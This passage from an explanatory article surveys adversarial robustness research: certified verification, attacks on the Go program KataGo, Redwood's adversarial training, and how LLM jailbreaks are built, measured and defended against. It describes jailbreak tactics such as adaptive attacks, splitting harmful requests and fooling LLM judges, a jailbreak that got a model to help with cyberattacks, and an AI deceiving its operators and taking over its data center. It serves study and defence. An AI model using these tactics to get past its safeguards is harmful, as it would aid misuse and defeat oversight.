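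In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial dataset in which accuracy and robustness conflict. One feature matches the class, say, 95 percent of the time, and an attacker cannot flip it. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the class. Adding them up predicts the class almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse all their correlations with a small shift. Tsipras and colleagues proved that on such data any classifier with 99 percent accuracy on clean inputs has at most 19 percent accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95 percent on both.

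Real images may be easier to classify robustly. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes in CIFAR-10 and other standard datasets, and found them to be more than twice the largest change an attacker is usually allowed to make. The norm balls around these images therefore don't overlap across classes, so a function that classifies every point in them correctly must exist. This doesn't show how to learn one that also works on new images, which the article described as the harder problem.

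### A guarantee from random noise

In early 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published an analysis of randomized smoothing, which gives robustness guarantees for large networks without examining their units. The defender can use any classifier f to build a new one, g. To classify an input x, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of x, runs f on each, and returns the most common answer. A small change to x barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change the the share of copies that receive each answer.

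Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer everywhere within a distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. The distance is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

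On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of test images as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5. An attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet input can alter each by only a third of a step on a 256-shade scale. The guarantee applies to g, not f, and it holds with high confidence instead of certainty because the defender estimates the probabilities by sampling. Certifying each image also takes many runs of the network. Still, it was a proof of robustness on full-size photographs, less than a year after the article had described verification as in its infancy.

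### What verifiers could prove by 2026

Verifiers that examine the units have also improved. The leading ones now start by computing a range for each unit's value over the whole neighborhood, rather than with linear programming, and pass these ranges forward to the output. In the example of the 10,000-pixel stop sign with a score of 0.6, changes of at most 0.005 per pixel can move the score by at most 0.5, so the label can't change.

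For deeper networks the ranges may be too wide. Suppose two units both compute max(0, x), where x lies between −1 and 1, and the output is 0.5 plus the first minus the second. The true output is always 0.5, but treating the units separately gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0. Both units are linear on each side, so their contributions cancel and the bound is exact. Repeated splitting like this is called branch and bound.

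Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared thirteen tools. One set of tasks came from ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Early attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days per property, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds per property, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. These networks have five inputs, so engineers can describe a whole class of encounters instead of checking inputs near known examples. Another set of tasks, on control systems with two to six inputs, covered the entire range of states. The article's first objection no longer holds for networks this small.

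It still does for images. The competition included six networks that its organizers describe as state-of-the-art for certified robustness. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image to check 10,000 test images on each network.

| Dataset and limit per pixel | Network | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided | Robust accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
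| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% and 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% and 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% and 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% and 32.36% |

The last column adds the undecided images to the proved ones, as in the invented example. At 2/255 the wide network has fewer proofs, but it could still be the more robust of the two. At 8/255 almost no images are undecided, and provability clearly comes with lower accuracy. These networks have a proved robust accuracy of about 35 percent, while the best model on the public leaderboard scores 75.28 percent in tests and has far higher clean accuracy.

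Verification tools can sometimes prove properties of large networks. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these let the attacker change only a single pixel. On two tiny vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, it proved 123 of 200 properties for perturbations of up to 1/255. No tool proved any of the 45 properties for road sign classifiers, which are the article's running example. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, so the networks did not have those properties and no tool could have proved them.

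Some tasks went beyond the usual norm balls. One was to check whether a digit classifier stays correct when a generative model skews the digit, and six tools settled all 72 cases. Another used camera movements, and the best tools proved 93 of 100 properties. Ladner and colleagues give examples of these movements, a hundredth of a millimeter forwards or backwards and a turn of 0.00025 degrees, which are too small for a driver to notice.

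Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one incorrect answer or invalid counterexample. Under the rules, a claimed proof stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go undetected. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors and came within three percent of the winning score. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

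### Settling for a probability

Worst-case proofs are demanding, so some researchers instead measure probabilistic robustness, the probability that a model still gives the right answer after a random perturbation from a stated distribution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, argue that this measure suits applications where the risk only has to stay below some acceptable level. They compared training methods on 229 models and found that adversarial training usually improved robustness to both random perturbations and attacks. Methods that targeted probabilistic robustness directly were more accurate on unperturbed inputs but less robust to attacks.

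This measure makes sense for camera noise but can be badly misleading when there is an attacker. The stop-sign model in the worked example has a probabilistic robustness of almost exactly 1 for changes of 0.01 per pixel, but an attacker limited to changes of that size can still fool it. An attacker who finds one input that the model gets wrong can also send it repeatedly.

### From norm balls to guaranteed safe AI

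Some researchers want proofs for far more capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in May 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The group includes Szegedy, whose 2013 paper introduced adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex.

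With a specification about effects, nobody would have to guess which pixels an attacker might change. The main objection is that nobody knows how to write one for a general-purpose system, where even "harm" has no agreed mathematical definition. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) deliberately write that today's methods check "properties" rather than "specifications".

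One task in the 2026 competition, on small networks that classify sentences, shows how large the gap is. Such a network might recognize when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, had a language model turn them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. A proof covers every point in the box but no paraphrase that falls outside it, and it assumes that the unverified language model works as intended.

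A proof about a network also has to connect to the world in which the network acts. Slides from a 2025 talk at the Topos Institute divide this into three steps: show that the whole system is safe if its controller has some property stated in physical terms, show that this property follows from a property of the network's inputs and outputs, and prove that the network has the second property. According to the slides, the last step is infeasible in an interactive theorem prover, where a person guides the proof, because networks are massive and have no meaningful parts to reason about separately. Automatic verifiers can do this step for small networks, but if the model of the world is wrong, the system could still be unsafe even though the proof is valid.

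The proposal looks most promising where engineers already have a specification, such as a power grid's limits on power flow, generation and voltage. The competition used these limits as the properties to check for networks that predict how to run a grid. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties and found counterexamples to six. Those networks have at most 680,000 parameters.

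## What the robustness record implied for AI safety

The 2018 article is about security and makes no argument about AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm that their designers did not intend. Goodfellow and Papernot had made one seventeen months earlier in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), written with Sandy Huang, Yan Duan, Pieter Abbeel and Jack Clark. They called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could work on in the short term. The usual question in safety, they wrote, was how to ensure that learning agents far more intelligent than people behave as their designers intend. Adversarial examples show that even simple models already behave in ways nobody intended. In one case, a change to the screen that a person could not see made a program playing Pong move its paddle down when it should have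 moved it up.

In 2017 one could still hope that such mistakes came from the models being weak, and that better models would stop making them.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go is a good test of that hope because the best programs play far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo trains by playing against itself, so it faces an opponent throughout, and an idealized version of this process provably ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo.

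The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games, but only against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule and ran the attack again. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it all. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 percent when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training this adversary took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

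The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it found a weakness in KataGo's play that human experts learned to exploit without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to the training games in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defense and two others. For the second, they alternated attack and defense for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each defended network. The search column in the table gives the number of positions the defended program searched per move.

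| Repair | New adversary | Search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known ring positions, December 2023 network | ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with newer attacks added, May 2024 network | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
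| Vision transformer | ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs worked well against the attacks they were built for. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to adversaries it had trained against. But the new attacks were mostly rings again, of a different size or with different stones inside. A person who learns to handle one ring can handle the others, but KataGo seems to have learned each variation separately. The December 2023 network also had a quite different weakness. Another adversary got it to give away two stones for nothing and won 91 percent of games at 512 positions per move.

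More search helps, as the 4 percent in the table shows, and the repairs made attacks require more computation, but still not a lot. The adversary that won 81 percent of its games used less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defended program. In the version they published in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues likewise concluded that none of the three defenses withstood an attacker who adapted to it.

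The Go results are strong evidence that skill alone does not make a program robust. Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than almost anywhere else, because the game has a narrow set of legal moves and a clear winner, and a program can become harder to exploit without playing worse in ordinary games. The results are weaker evidence that robustness is unachievable, because all the programs in these studies learned by a similar kind of self-play, which Tseng and colleagues suspect is the cause of their vulnerability. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but nobody had tested such methods against these attacks.

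### Training against the failures one has found

Safety researchers had reason to care about adversarial training even when there was no attacker. A system that controls something dangerous might fail only in a rare situation that never came up in training. If people or programs search for such situations beforehand, developers can train the system to handle them.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried this on a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, had a language model add one sentence to a three-sentence excerpt from a story. A second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation in which a character came to physical harm. They trained the classifier on about 166,000 labeled passages and then attacked it in three rounds:

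1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier accepted as safe.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the versions that still got through.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of injury.

After each round the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far, which made attacks slower. The average time contractors needed to fool the classifier rose from 13 minutes for the original to 26 minutes for the final one when they used the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 when they didn't.

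On passages that nobody had designed to fool them, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. The researchers had set the classifiers so strictly that they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, which left few misses to remove. With so few misses, the test could have failed to detect a real improvement.

Passages that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its weaknesses had been there from the start and had survived three rounds of attacks. The remaining failures did seem milder. In the worst of ten sampled passages against the original classifier, a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten against the final one only implied that someone's father had died earlier. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, with different tactics from the contractors', they found passages with direct injuries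 that the classifier accepted. Redwood later said its first announcement had been too positive, and its researchers suspected the classifier had partly learned to recognize the contractors' style.

This was one experiment on a small model, and Ziegler and colleagues think many of the failures came from the model's limited understanding of text. A larger model would probably have failed less often. Still, the pattern closely matches the Go results. Training removed much of the weakness to the attacks the researchers had tried, but other attacks still worked.

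### Jailbreaks and the missing norm ball

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. An input that gets past this training is called a jailbreak. Here too, the attacker acts after the defender. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues re-examined twelve defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, a result similar to that for the thirteen image defenses in 2020.

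Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the problem has become harder since research moved from image classifiers to large language models (LLMs). Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr had helped break many of the defenses built for image classifiers.

Success is harder to define for a jailbreak than for an attack on an image classifier, whose output anyone can check against the label. A jailbreak succeeds if the output is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Many of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless to an attacker. An attacker can also fool the judge, and a defense that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses.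 Human review doesn't easily solve these problems, because non-experts can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

Attacks on language models also have no natural limit. In work on images, the norm ball limited how much an attacker could change an image, so that the right answer stayed the same. A language model should never give certain kinds of help, whatever the input, so there is no original input to stay close to. An attacker who has the model's parameters can even retrain it. Retraining would be a pointless attack on an image classifier, since anyone can make a classifier worse, but it is a serious one if the attacker wants information the model contains.

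The worst case is hard to find without a limit or a formula for harm. Text comes in discrete units, so an attacker can't change it slightly along a gradient as they can with a pixel. According to Rando and colleagues, human experts still found better attacks than automatic methods did as of 2026. Defenders therefore lack a strong automatic attack to use in adversarial training.

Language models are also harder to test than image classifiers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that automatic attacks almost always succeed against an undefended image classifier but often fail against a language model, even one with no defense. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. Evaluators must also check that a defended model is still useful, since a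 model can avoid all harmful answers by refusing every request. Developers often update their models without announcing it, so other researchers can't repeat the test.

Both papers recommend working on smaller, measurable problems. Schwinn and colleagues would test one kind of harm at a time. Some benchmarks instead average the results for different kinds, and count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure of robustness even for models that nobody trained to avoid it. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating an attack on a real product is useful even if nobody can define the harm precisely, but they want researchers to state whether their aim is security or scientific understanding.

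### Are newer models harder to break?

Rando and colleagues also present objections to their own position. One is that the norm ball was always a toy problem, and that research looks harder now because it deals with real threats. This seems right, but it doesn't help anyone measure progress. Another is that defending against jailbreaks is a simpler task than image classification, because the defense only has to prevent certain outputs. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into individually harmless questions.

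The strongest replies are about practice. Developers now protect a model with several safeguards, which together may make failures rare enough even if each one is imperfect. Newer models also seem harder to attack than older ones.

Developers have some evidence that defenses help. In early 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 percent and raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. When Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge. At about the same time, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that attacks usually succeeded less often when a reasoning model had more computing time to answer, though not for every kind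 of attack. Attacks on KataGo also succeeded less often when it searched more.

Government testers found a similar mixture. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is based on two years of tests. The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) gives times for this kind of comparison, from ten minutes to seven hours.

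Davies attributes the improvement to developers' effort and investment, such as adding separate classifiers, rather than to the models becoming more capable. Across models, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The Go studies led to the same conclusion about a very different kind of system. Protection also varies by type of request. On one model, finding jailbreaks took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

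Making an attack require seven hours of expert work is progress, which is hard to reconcile with the title of Rando and colleagues' paper. They answer that the average case has improved while the worst case has barely changed. How much this progress helps depends on the attacker. A careless or impatient person may give up, but a group that wants to do serious damage can easily spend seven hours. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, others may be able to reuse it.

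For this reason some researchers now measure how much effort an attack takes instead of asking whether one exists. Security engineers have long done this with locks and codes. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the computation an attacker needs before half the attempts succeed, for ten language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They argue that defenders should aim to make attacks require more computation than realistic attackers have, and need not aim for perfect robustness.

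Their figures show that measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. Going from a model with half a billion parameters to one of the same family with 7 billion made a gradient-based attack 20 times as expensive, but it made the cheapest attack, which a sensible attacker would use, only 2.8 times as expensive. More training did not always help. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the cheapest attack succeeded on every request before safety-relevant training, on 50 percent after the first stage and on 90 percent after the last. In another case, additional safety training cut the success rate of one attack from 98 to 75 percent but raised that of the gradient-based attack from 36 to 67 percent, so a developer who tested only the first attack would have seen only the improvement.

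It is also unclear whether more computation favors attackers or defenders. In experiments with language models of different sizes, when defenders doubled the computation for adversarial training, attackers needed more computation to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much. However, the training became more effective as the models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage.

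By July 2026, FAR.AI, the research group behind much of the Go work, had announced a public comparison of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get each model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The announcement's subtitle says that frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model", which is fair, since an attacker can choose which model to use. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and worked on both Go studies, had become more hopeful about defenses against misuse. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a July 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, introduces him as "until recently fairly bearish" about them. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model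 at the time, to help with cyberattacks.

### Where the analogy stops

In most of this research, an outsider makes a system fail at something its designers built it to do. Much of AI safety is instead concerned that a system might skillfully pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The ring attack made KataGo misjudge the position, for example, but KataGo's goal was still to win, as its developer wanted.

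Schwinn and colleagues define adversarial alignment as an aligned model's ability to keep its intended objective when someone manipulates the input. They assume the model already has the right objective. A model with a bad objective could resist every jailbreak and still do harm on ordinary inputs, and a model with the right objective could still be tricked, as KataGo was.

Redwood's researchers made the same distinction when they looked back at their experiment. They wrote that when a classifier misses an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, the failure is one of ability, not intent. A bigger model would have improved their results without teaching them much about alignment. They wanted to move to tasks in which only a capable model could cause the catastrophe, because the disasters that worried them most, such as an AI system deceiving its operators and taking control of its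 own data center, require a lot of skill.

The robustness record does bear on one proposed remedy for bad goals, adversarial training on situations in which a model would act on them. Redwood's researchers still considered this among the most promising approaches. But they expected a problem they had seen with their small classifier to persist in much more powerful systems: if the attacks used in training are too weak to fool the model, it may learn to resist only those attacks and remain unsafe elsewhere.
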